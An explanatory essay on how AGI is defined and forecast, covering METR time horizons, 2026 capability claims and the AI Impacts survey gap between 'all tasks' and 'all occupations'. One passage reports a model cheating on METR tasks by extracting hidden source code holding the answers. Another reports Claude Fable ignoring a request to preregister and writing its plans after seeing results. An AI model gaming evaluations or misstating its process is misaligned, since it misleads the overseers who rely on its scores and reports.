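The battery can't settle the disputes of 2026, because Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for it still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August of that year. Newer models might well do better on memory, but there are no published scores to confirm this.

### How often a system has to succeed

None of the six definitions specifies an error rate, and METR's time horizons show how much this matters. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so a model's 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) is shorter than its 50% horizon.

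METR found that GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Newer models have much longer horizons, but these figures still show how much the horizon depends on the required success rate. Someone who needs GPT-5 to succeed 80% of the time can give it tasks only about a fifth as long as someone who is satisfied with 50%. Many jobs need at least 99%, and an accountant who got one tax return in five wrong would soon lose clients. If success keeps falling along the same S-shaped curve (a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length), GPT-5's 99% horizon is about 30 seconds, though that is a long extrapolation.

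The date a system meets a definition also depends on the required success rate. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, notes that the 80% horizon has grown exponentially, as the 50% horizon has. If horizons double every four months and the ratio between them stays the same, models reach any given task length at 80% success about ten months after they reach it at 50%. On the extrapolated curve, they reach it at 99% about two years and eight months after they reach it at 50%.

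#### What METR's measurements leave uncertain

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Suppose a model appears to pass 70 of 100 tasks but cheated on 20 of those 70. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if testers discard the 20 tasks. A time horizon calculated from these results would vary too.

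Changing the tasks also changes the scale. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on two versions of its task suite. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, though with only seven models the true figure could be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39. At 1.2, a 16-fold increase on the old suite would be about a 28-fold increase on the new. Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in an audit of evidence about AI progress came from METR's time horizon programme. Those 52 results all depend on the same tasks and methods, so they are much weaker evidence than 52 independent studies would be.

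*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this is evidence that the models METR tested cannot yet do every task in the field.

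Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate how well AI does real research. Data from inside OpenAI suggest that the length of real research tasks its agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a useful check because nobody chose the tasks for being easy to grade. But the tasks could have become harder over time, which would hide improvement here as it could in OpenAI's success rates, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to METR's tests.

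### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Four days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

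AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Readers have to supply their own, and whether the claims of AGI are true depends on what they choose.

The claims are easiest to defend under a definition that requires only breadth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because people could ask the first large language models to do an open-ended range of things. Astra is AGI by that definition, but the models of 2023 were too, so it would be odd to say that the AGI era began with Astra.

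Competent AGI, the level at which a system matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, fits Brockman's remarks better. Brockman emphasised that Astra can control a computer and work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed. OpenAI reported scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. But a score of 72.6% is the share of the test that a system passed, or of the marks it earned, not its percentile among skilled adults. To show that Astra is Competent AGI, somebody would have to compare it with skilled adults on a wide range of tasks.

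Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, Huang's statement is true if Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The published scores don't measure this either. Under a definition that requires one system to do every task, the statement is almost certainly false, because the later GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet Epoch's standard for its own employees.

#### Two scores on one test

The most striking evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured Astra with two different harnesses (the software that connects a model to the test). Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to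 the next.

The 99.9% score is the better figure for deciding whether a system can solve these puzzles at all. A capability definition is about what a system can do, and the adapter can reasonably count as part of the system, just as a person taking a test may remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism of this score because rival developers can't use the same adapter. That is a good reason to use the 62.7% score when comparing Astra with other companies' models.

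Astra also learned efficiently, using fewer actions than the median human in the foundation's comparison group on 96% of levels. This is evidence that it can learn new skills, which Competent AGI requires. But the evidence is limited to puzzles in closed environments where the same action always has the same effect, unlike most work.

The foundation said it was "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI", even though the top score left almost no room for improvement. This is consistent, because passing a test can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. If AGI has to learn new skills efficiently, a low score is evidence against a system being AGI, but a perfect score leaves its other abilities untested. The foundation also didn't claim that Astra is *not* AGI, so its statement is compatible with any definition that covers more than these puzzles.

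#### What other tests show

The AGI Society checked Astra against a long list of tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation. It found evidence that Astra has several of the abilities tested, but nobody had evaluated Astra directly on others. For the imitation game, it relied on results from earlier GPT models. A newer model can probably do whatever its predecessors could, but developers sometimes make a model worse at one thing while improving another, so testing Astra itself would be better.

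The Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Soon after the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. The proof may show OpenAI's progress, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it. Both models would count under a definition that allows a collection of machines, such as HLMI, but a definition that requires a single system needs separate evidence for each.

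Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there must be trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If so, Astra can't do every task, but it might still do most. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doubted that Astra had achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. The lack of an agreed definition is a good objection to Huang's unqualified statement, but people can still choose a definition, state it and check whether Astra meets it. They can agree on the result even if they disagree about what AGI means.

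Some of the researchers Musser interviewed want AGI to meet conditions that have little to do with the tasks it can do. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be compact and would learn from far less text than people read. Two systems could do the same tasks while only one met Bach's condition, so it isn't part of a capability definition. Ben Goertzel, an early promoter of the idea of AGI, said that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster. Most definitions require human-level performance, so the evidence against Astra would have to be things Goertzel can do that it can't. Goertzel does think Astra lacks a creative spark, but this would have to be tested before it could refute a claim that Astra meets a definition.

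### Jagged AGI

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked in the newsletter One Useful Thing whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was AGI. Unlike Brockman and Huang, Mollick gave a definition. He required AGI to match most human experts at most of the intellectual work that people can do on a computer. He concluded that Fable was "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

From a single request, Fable worked out how to control a small USB keyboard with light-up keys and wrote six games for it. It designed a business that would tell sales representatives which local projects were getting funding, and produced the first issues by reading the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. It turned a notoriously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into a website, in which Mollick found no major errors.

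Most of the failures were failures of judgement. The first version of the literature website was accurate but dull, and Fable confidently explained the rhythm and wording of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed these problems within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed them out. Fable's original research paper on company registration fees grew to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had asked it to preregister its methods, which means publishing the plan before seeing the results. It didn't, and it wrote some of the plans after it had earlier results.

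Mollick's verdict would become a plain "yes" under a slightly looser definition, such as one that let a person give feedback along the way, and a clear "no" under HLMI, which requires unaided machines to do every task. He says his definition leaves out most jobs because they involve more than using a computer.

His evidence is too limited to show whether Fable can do "most" tasks, even under his own definition. He describes about six projects, which he chose himself. Even if he had chosen them at random and Fable had completed them all, it might still have been unable to do as many as 39% of tasks. He also stopped the business experiment before finding out whether Fable could run the company.

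Jaggedness makes small samples even less informative. People who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in others, as Fourati notes, so an employer can learn a lot about a candidate from a short interview and a few qualifications. For a jagged system, success at one task is weaker evidence of success at related tasks, so testers need to check more of them separately. Fable, for example, could write the research paper but didn't shorten it, though a person who can write a good paper can almost certainly tell when it is too long.

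### The Riemann hypothesis and driving

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Two days later, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. He didn't say which model he meant, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), and he gave no specific evidence in his post.

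The proof itself has good support. Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative maintain the language and work on its main library of mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November. The two groups used several independent checking programs, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

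A computer check can also mislead if the formal statement differs slightly from the famous problem. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's statement of the hypothesis. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, but not the more general version that Alpöge also claims to have proved. The original proof ran to about 17 million lines, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. As of early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize, and the mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

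The result is therefore almost certainly correct, but it doesn't show that Claude worked alone. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances involving some mathematics he hadn't fully mastered.

Musk's claim is true if superintelligence means outdoing all human experts at one important intellectual task, with some human help. But a chess program that beats every human would also meet that standard, or come close. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as outdoing the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. One proof is far too little evidence of that, even if it is the most impressive result in the history of AI.

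Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that this was a strange kind of superintelligence, given that there were still no level 5 self-driving cars, which can drive in all conditions without human help. NDTV (2026) quotes him as saying that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to the abilities of an eight-year-old.

LeCun is right if AGI or superintelligence has to cover physical tasks, as HLMI does, but his examples are irrelevant to definitions that exclude them, such as METR's. He also holds AI to a higher standard than the teenagers he compares it with, because few people could drive safely in all conditions after 20 hours of practice.

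LeCun's remark about the 20 hours can also be read as a point about learning, which would matter even for some definitions that exclude physical work. A system that needs billions of hours of driving data to learn what a person learns in a few weeks may struggle with any new task for which little data exists. One reader objected that the teenager had already had 17 years of training. This is partly fair, since a child learns a lot about moving objects, distances and other people before starting to drive. But a large AI model has also had a lot of training before it is given a new task. A better comparison would give a person and a model the same new task and measure how much practice each needs. ARC-AGI-3 does this with puzzles, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on nearly every level.

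## Why surveys date "all tasks" decades before "all occupations"

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about when machines will be able to do everything people do, asking some about tasks and others about occupations. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, though they ought to be close because occupations consist of tasks.

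Either date could appear in a headline as the year experts expect AGI, so it matters why the dates differ and how far to trust each.

### Two questions about almost the same event

Grace has led four rounds of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, for which the team wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied. By 2023 the team was writing to researchers who had published in six conferences and journals, at about 20,000 addresses, and 15% replied. The invitations said little about the topic so that people with strong views about AI risk would be no more likely than others to respond. The team also offered $50 for a completed survey.

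According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 95% of the people who answered any question in the 2023 survey finished it. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond and expected human-level machines sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task. The question about full automation of labor (FAOL) went to a different group, and 774 people answered it. It defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL as the point when all occupations are fully automatable. Both questions exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

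The published dates come from the average of the curves that the team fitted to people's answers.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI: 50% chance by | FAOL: 50% chance by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 paper gives waiting times of 45 and 122 years, which the table adds to 2016. The team first published the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, then changed it to 2060 after small corrections to its code and data. It collected the last set of answers in December 2024 but published them in September 2026, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates for that round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The article also reports that the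 survey team still considers the reason for the gap unclear.

The two dates don't even move together. Between 2016 and 2022, HLMI came one year closer while FAOL moved 26 years further away.

### Why the order is backwards

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks that make up any occupation. Grace and colleagues write that reaching HLMI seems to mean that FAOL has either already happened or is close. The wording of the FAOL question also treats an occupation as a task, referring to machines built "to carry out the task" better and more cheaply. Anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 should therefore give FAOL at least a 50% chance by then. The survey's average forecast doesn't give FAOL a 50% chance until 2116, 69 years later.

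The gap looks even stranger beside the forecasts of what happens after HLMI. Respondents estimated how likely it was that global technological progress would then speed up dramatically. The median answer was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within 30 years. So if HLMI arrived in 2047, explosive progress would probably have begun by 2077. If FAOL then arrived in 2116, that progress would have gone on for about 40 years before anybody could build machines for the last few occupations. Different people answered the two sets of questions, so perhaps no single respondent believes all of this, but it is hard to describe a world in which all three forecasts come true.

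The team also asked about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought this argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. These answers have hardly changed since 2016, although the expected date of HLMI has changed a lot.

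### The date for "AI researcher"

Before answering the question about all occupations, the same respondents estimated when machines would be able to do four jobs. The 2016 paper groups these estimates by where respondents took their first degree. The table shows how many years after 2016 each milestone reaches a 50% chance in their estimates.

| Milestone | Educated in Asia | Educated in North America |
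|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 41 |
| HLMI (every task) | 30 | 74 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 124 |
| FAOL (all occupations) | 104 | 169 |

HLMI covers an AI researcher's work, so it can't arrive before machines can do that job. Yet respondents educated in North America put HLMI 50 years before the automation of AI research, and those educated in Asia put it 79 years before. Respondents educated in Europe expected AI research to be automated in 80 years, also much later than the 45 years that the whole sample gave for HLMI. 80,000 Hours reported the same problem in the 2023 answers.

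Chance is a poor explanation for a gap of more than 50 years that has appeared in all four rounds. Different people gave the HLMI dates and the job dates, so the two would probably differ somewhat by chance. But the team assigned people to questions at random, so neither group should be systematically more pessimistic, and in 2023 both groups were large. The 2016 figures are especially rough, because dividing 352 respondents by region and question leaves small groups.

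It also can't explain the last two rows for Asia, where the same group dated the automation of AI researchers five years after that of all occupations, which include AI researchers. Some respondents may have contradicted themselves, or their answers may have been consistent but the fitted curves crossed when the team extended them a century ahead.

The table also shows that most of the gap between HLMI and FAOL comes from the late date for automating AI researchers. Among respondents educated in North America, the date for FAOL is 95 years after the date for HLMI, and the date for AI researchers is 50 years after it. Among those educated in Asia, the date for AI researchers accounts for the whole gap. Explaining why researchers expect their own job to last so long would therefore explain much of the difference between "all tasks" and "all occupations".

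One clue is that respondents give a much earlier date when the question describes their work as a task rather than an occupation. In 2023, they expected machines to be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper within 19 years, five years before HLMI. The job also includes tasks such as choosing a research programme and training students, which could justify a later date for the whole job, but not one later than HLMI, because HLMI covers those tasks too.

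### Testing the explanations

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they list several possibilities. Answers to other survey questions allow at least a rough test of most of them.

The first possible explanation is physical work. People may think of office tasks when they hear "machine intelligence" but of plumbers and nurses when they hear "occupations". Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that this would be a misreading, because HLMI covers all tasks and not only intellectual ones. The misreading would still explain the gap if respondents expected robots to lag far behind software.

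But they don't seem to expect this. In 2023 they thought machines would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, seven years before HLMI. In 2016 they expected truck drivers and surgeons to be automatable decades before AI researchers. When asked in 2023 for an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, respondents most often named computer and mathematical occupations (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). Healthcare, which includes plenty of physical work, came third with 56, ahead of management and the arts. A few people may well have had robots in mind, but physical work can't be the main reason for a late FAOL date if most of the occupations respondents consider hardest to automate involve sitting at a computer.

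Another possibility is that respondents thought about when employers would actually replace people, even though the question told them not to. "Full automation of labor" (FAOL) sounds like a change in the labour market. Sarma and colleagues made this mistake in their 2026 RAND report on AGI forecasts, where they describe FAOL as requiring deployment. Respondents who spent fifteen minutes on the whole survey could have made it too.

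The dates for single jobs count against this explanation too. In 2016, respondents expected truck driving to be automatable in only 10 to 13 years, depending on where they had studied. Replacing the world's truck drivers would take much longer than building a truck that drives itself, so these look like dates for feasibility. If respondents had been thinking about adoption, they should also have given AI researchers a fairly early date, since AI companies are quick to use their own products. Still, the survey can't rule out that some respondents read "automatable" correctly in the questions about single jobs but thought of adoption when they read "full automation of labor".

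Also, only the HLMI question includes the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents who expect a war or an economic collapse might therefore give a later date for FAOL.

The assumption of no major disruption could explain the whole gap only if respondents thought disruption was extremely likely. In 2023, the average chance of HLMI was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Linear interpolation gives 30% by 2037, while the average chance of FAOL by then was only 10%. If the assumption were the only difference between the questions, respondents would have to believe that a disaster would prevent two-thirds of the cases in which machines would otherwise reach this level by 2037. Few people are that pessimistic about the 14 years after the survey. The assumption also can't explain why respondents expected AI researchers to be automated so long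 after surgeons, because neither of those questions includes it.

The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. People answering the HLMI question can think about tasks in general, while people answering the FAOL question have just estimated when four specific jobs will be automatable and named one of the hardest jobs to automate. If they said that AI researchers' jobs won't be automatable for a century, they can't consistently say that all occupations will be automatable in 30 years.

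Naming hard cases could make a large difference because "all" depends on the slowest case. Suppose five very hard occupations each have an independent 87% chance of being automatable by 2060. The chance that all five will be automatable by then is about 50% (0.87⁵). Someone who pictures only one of them would put the chance of full automation by 2060 at 87% instead of 50%. If the HLMI group did this, its dates were too early for the question it was answering.

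However, the order of the questions doesn't fully explain the date for AI researchers, because respondents gave that date before they had to name one of the last occupations. The word "occupation" also seems to matter. People may think of a task as a short piece of work with a clear result, like those in AI benchmarks, and of an occupation as everything a colleague does in a year. On that reading, machines could do every "task" long before they could do a job. This fits the early date for writing a paper and the late date for being a researcher. The effect would be strongest when AI researchers consider their own field, because they know its difficulties in more detail than those of a job like truck driving.

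This explanation and the order of the questions seem better than the other explanations, and both could be true. AI Impacts could test them cheaply by asking one random group about FAOL without the earlier questions about particular jobs, and asking another to name the task they think machines will master last before asking about HLMI. It could also ask the same people both questions side by side. Many would presumably notice the conflict and change one answer, and it would be useful to know which.

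### How small differences in probability become decades

Part of the gap comes from how the team turns answers into dates. The 2023 forecasts reached a 10% chance in 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, only ten years apart. The gap grows to 69 years at 50% because the FAOL curve takes 79 years to rise from 10% to 50%, about half a percentage point a year on average, while the HLMI curve takes 20 years. On a curve that flat, a difference of a few percentage points moves the 50% date by a decade or more.

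Much of the FAOL curve also lies beyond any year the survey asked about. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and for occupations the last of these was 50 years away. Suppose one of them gives FAOL an 8% chance within 10 years, 16% within 20 and 35% within 50. A gamma curve fitted to these answers reaches 50% after about 80 years. If the answers are 7%, 13% and 30% instead, it reaches 50% after about 97 years. The medians differ by about 17 years, although the answers differ by at most five percentage points and don't cover anything after year 50.

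The same questions for HLMI stopped at 40 years because of a mistake in an early round, which the team kept so that results would stay comparable. This is unlikely to explain much of the gap, but it means the two curves are based on slightly different information.

Some people answered "never", which the team entered as 100 million years. Anyone who gives this answer for all three probabilities adds nothing to the average probability for this century or the next. If a fifth of respondents did so, the others would have to average 62.5% before the combined forecast reached 50%. If more people say "never" about occupations than about tasks, perhaps because they are thinking of priests or politicians, the FAOL date could be decades later even if everyone else answered both questions the same way.

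The question format affects the forecast even when the event is the same. In 2023, respondents who were asked for probabilities by fixed years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years, while those who were asked for years at fixed probabilities gave it the same chance within only 17. The two formats are logically equivalent, and respondents received one at random. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so the team gives them equal weight. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between about 2040 and about 2057.

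Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and stresses that both main steps, fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves, require judgement. Adamczewski also pools the answers about HLMI and FAOL. This makes sense if the two questions describe the same event and the wording causes the gap, because the survey already pools answers from its two formats.

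A pooled 50% date for the 2023 survey must fall between the separate dates of 2047 and 2116, and its position depends on the weights. If the average chance in 2070 were 65% for HLMI and 36% for FAOL, equal weights would give a pooled chance of about 50%, so the pooled date would be 2070. Counting every respondent equally would give HLMI 69% of the weight, because more people answered that question. The pooled chance in 2070 would then be 56%, so the pooled date would be earlier. There's no strong reason to prefer either method, because the group sizes reflect how the survey team divided up its questions.

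Pooling the two groups' answers makes less sense if they understood the questions differently. If one group dated the automation of short pieces of work and the other dated the automation of whole careers, the average is not a forecast of either. Pooling does at least prevent people from choosing whichever date suits their argument.

### What the surveys can still show

The surveys are better at showing how opinion changes than at giving a date. The team has kept the wording almost identical since 2016, so if the wording makes one date too late, it should do so by a similar amount in every round. Between 2022 and 2023 both dates moved earlier, HLMI by 13 years and FAOL by 48. The shift in HLMI doesn't depend on the answer format, because even the format that produced later dates in 2023 gave a shorter wait (34 years) than the combined forecast in 2022 (37 years). The team invited authors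 from four more conferences and journals in 2023, but respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest.

The reason they changed their minds is less clear. Over the same period, the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If people had estimated the date for "every task" by thinking about particular tasks, the HLMI date should have moved by an amount closer to that average. The launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys may have given researchers a general sense that AI was moving fast, which affected their answers to broad questions more than to narrow ones.

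The answers also show how much researchers disagree. In 2016, respondents educated in North America expected HLMI 44 years later than those educated in Asia. In 2023, respondents educated outside Asia still expected it 11 years later than those educated there. Ninety per cent of respondents thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI "not much" or "a moderate amount", so many may not realise how widely opinions vary.

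The surveys support only a weak conclusion about when AI research will be automated. If the HLMI forecast from 2024 is read as covering every task, it implies at least a 50% chance that machines will be able to do AI research by 2042. The 2016 forecasts for AI researchers, taken at face value, put the same event close to the end of this century or in the next. A planner who uses either answer to date this milestone should say which one and why.

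The most recent answers are also old, since people gave them in December 2024, before GPT-5. Portfolio also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences the team recruits from. Those researchers have seen the most capable systems, but they may also have reasons to be optimistic about their employers' products.

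People can check most forecasts of single tasks within ten years, which makes these forecasts more useful in one respect than either headline date. In 2016, the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026, and we can now compare both dates with what AI systems do.

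## How forecasts handle the gap between capability and use

The dates from Grace and colleagues' surveys are for when somebody could build the machines, regardless of how long employers then take to use them. Other forecasters include part of this delay in their dates, estimate it separately, or predict AI's effects without dating a capability.

### Price and availability

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel a definition that includes the start of the delay between capability and use. It requires a system to be on sale and to cost at most five times as much to run as a person costs.

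Suppose a laboratory finishes a system at the start of 2040 that performs well enough but costs 40 times as much as a person. The laboratory tests it for a year before selling it, and its cost falls fourfold each year. The system goes on sale at the start of 2041 at ten times the cost of a person, and falls to five times by mid-2041. AGI then arrives eighteen months after the capability, even if no employer has bought the system.

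The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert's forecast was 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records from earlier forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. On the same assumption, their median year was 2047.

### A list of tests

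Metaculus has two questions about AGI that depend on lists of tests. The easier one, about "weakly general" AI, uses tests that a typical college graduate could easily pass, according to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*. The harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020), uses tests that at least some people can pass. Each question requires a single system to pass all four of its tests.

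| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, by convincing judges that the human is the machine | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, multiple-choice questions that require knowledge about the world | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions known as MMLU |
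| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, using only images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming problems, at the first attempt |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions written for people |

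In July 2026, the median dates on Metaculus's list of AGI questions were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI. The date for general AI hasn't changed much since October 2025, when it was June 2033, and it was August 2032 in the spring of 2026. The middle half of the combined forecast in October 2025 ran from October 2028 to June 2045. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a prediction market that copies Anthony's criteria, gave an expected date in 2036. That figure is an average, so a small chance of very late dates can pull it well past the median.

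These milestones have no price limit and don't require any customers. Somebody still has to run the tests, which may take a while because companies have little to earn from having a robot build a model car. Some of the time until August 2028 may also be spent waiting for somebody to give one system all four of the easier tests.

Because of the model car, "general AI" could also arrive years after software that can do all the work of an accounting firm.

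### Capability and use as separate steps

Metaculus separates the arrival of AGI from its effects by asking about the world "five years after AGI". One question is whether there will be universal basic income by then, and in the spring of 2026 forecasters gave this a 35% chance. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree on this probability. The 35% deserves little weight, since the estimate had moved by ten points within a week.

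Tom Davidson combined capability and use in one model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for Open Philanthropy. In the model, training an AI to do a task requires a certain amount of computing power, and running it requires a further amount. As companies spend more on chips, and as chips and algorithms improve, AI can do more tasks. Some of those tasks are research into chips and algorithms, so AI starts to speed up its own improvement. But a trained system can do only as much work as the available chips allow. If a country needs a million copies of an AI accountant and has the chips for 50,000, people still do most of the accounting.

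Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could readily do all of them. The median estimate was about three years. AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would profit from doing the engineering and changing their working methods to have AI do it, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority.

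Suppose an AI system can handle insurance claims. One insurer could connect the system to its records in eight months and would save money, so AI can readily do the task there. A second insurer keeps its records on paper and would need three years. If most insurers were like the second, AI could do the task but couldn't readily do it. Davidson's milestone is therefore stricter than feasibility. It still doesn't require anybody to use the system, so AI can readily do the task at the first insurer even if that insurer has other priorities and doesn't use it.

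Forecasting models that start from computing power are hard to check against recent systems. Costa examined the public record of 62 AI systems and found that only seven had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon. Developers hadn't released enough information to estimate training compute for any of the sample's closed models from 2026, and METR hadn't measured any of the 35 open-weight models. Forecasters can fit a trend to the seven systems, but they can't tell from it whether more computing power, better algorithms or a change in the tests caused the improvement.

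### Forecasting effects directly

Some forecasters predict how much AI will change the world instead of what it will be capable of. "Transformative AI", for instance, usually means AI that causes a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Such a forecast already includes the delay between capability and use, so adding a lag would count that delay twice.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has forecast AI's effects on society as well as AGI. For the effects, it used Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their impact. Credit cards are at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would be at Level 8 by 2040, 24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86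 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture (Level 9 or above) by 2040. Their AGI forecast implies only about a 22% chance that the panel will agree by then that AGI exists. Even if AI had that much impact in every future with AGI by 2040, the other 13 percentage points would be futures in which it had that much impact without AGI. This comparison is rough, because one forecast is an average and the other comes from medians, but it suggests that many experts expect AI to change society a great deal before it reaches AGI.

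Forecasts of effects are harder to check than forecasts of capability. In 2040, people could easily agree about how widely firms use AI and still argue about whether AI matters as much as the invention of agriculture did.

### Adding a lag to a date

If *C* is the date when a system with some capability first exists, and *L* is the deployment lag, the date *U* when the system reaches a stated level of use is

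*U* = *C* + *L*

If a system first exists in 2032 (*C*) and takes six years (*L*) to reach half of accounting firms, it reaches that level of use in 2038. Forecasters don't know *C* or *L* in advance, so they have to treat both as distributions, and adding the two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of *C* + *L*.

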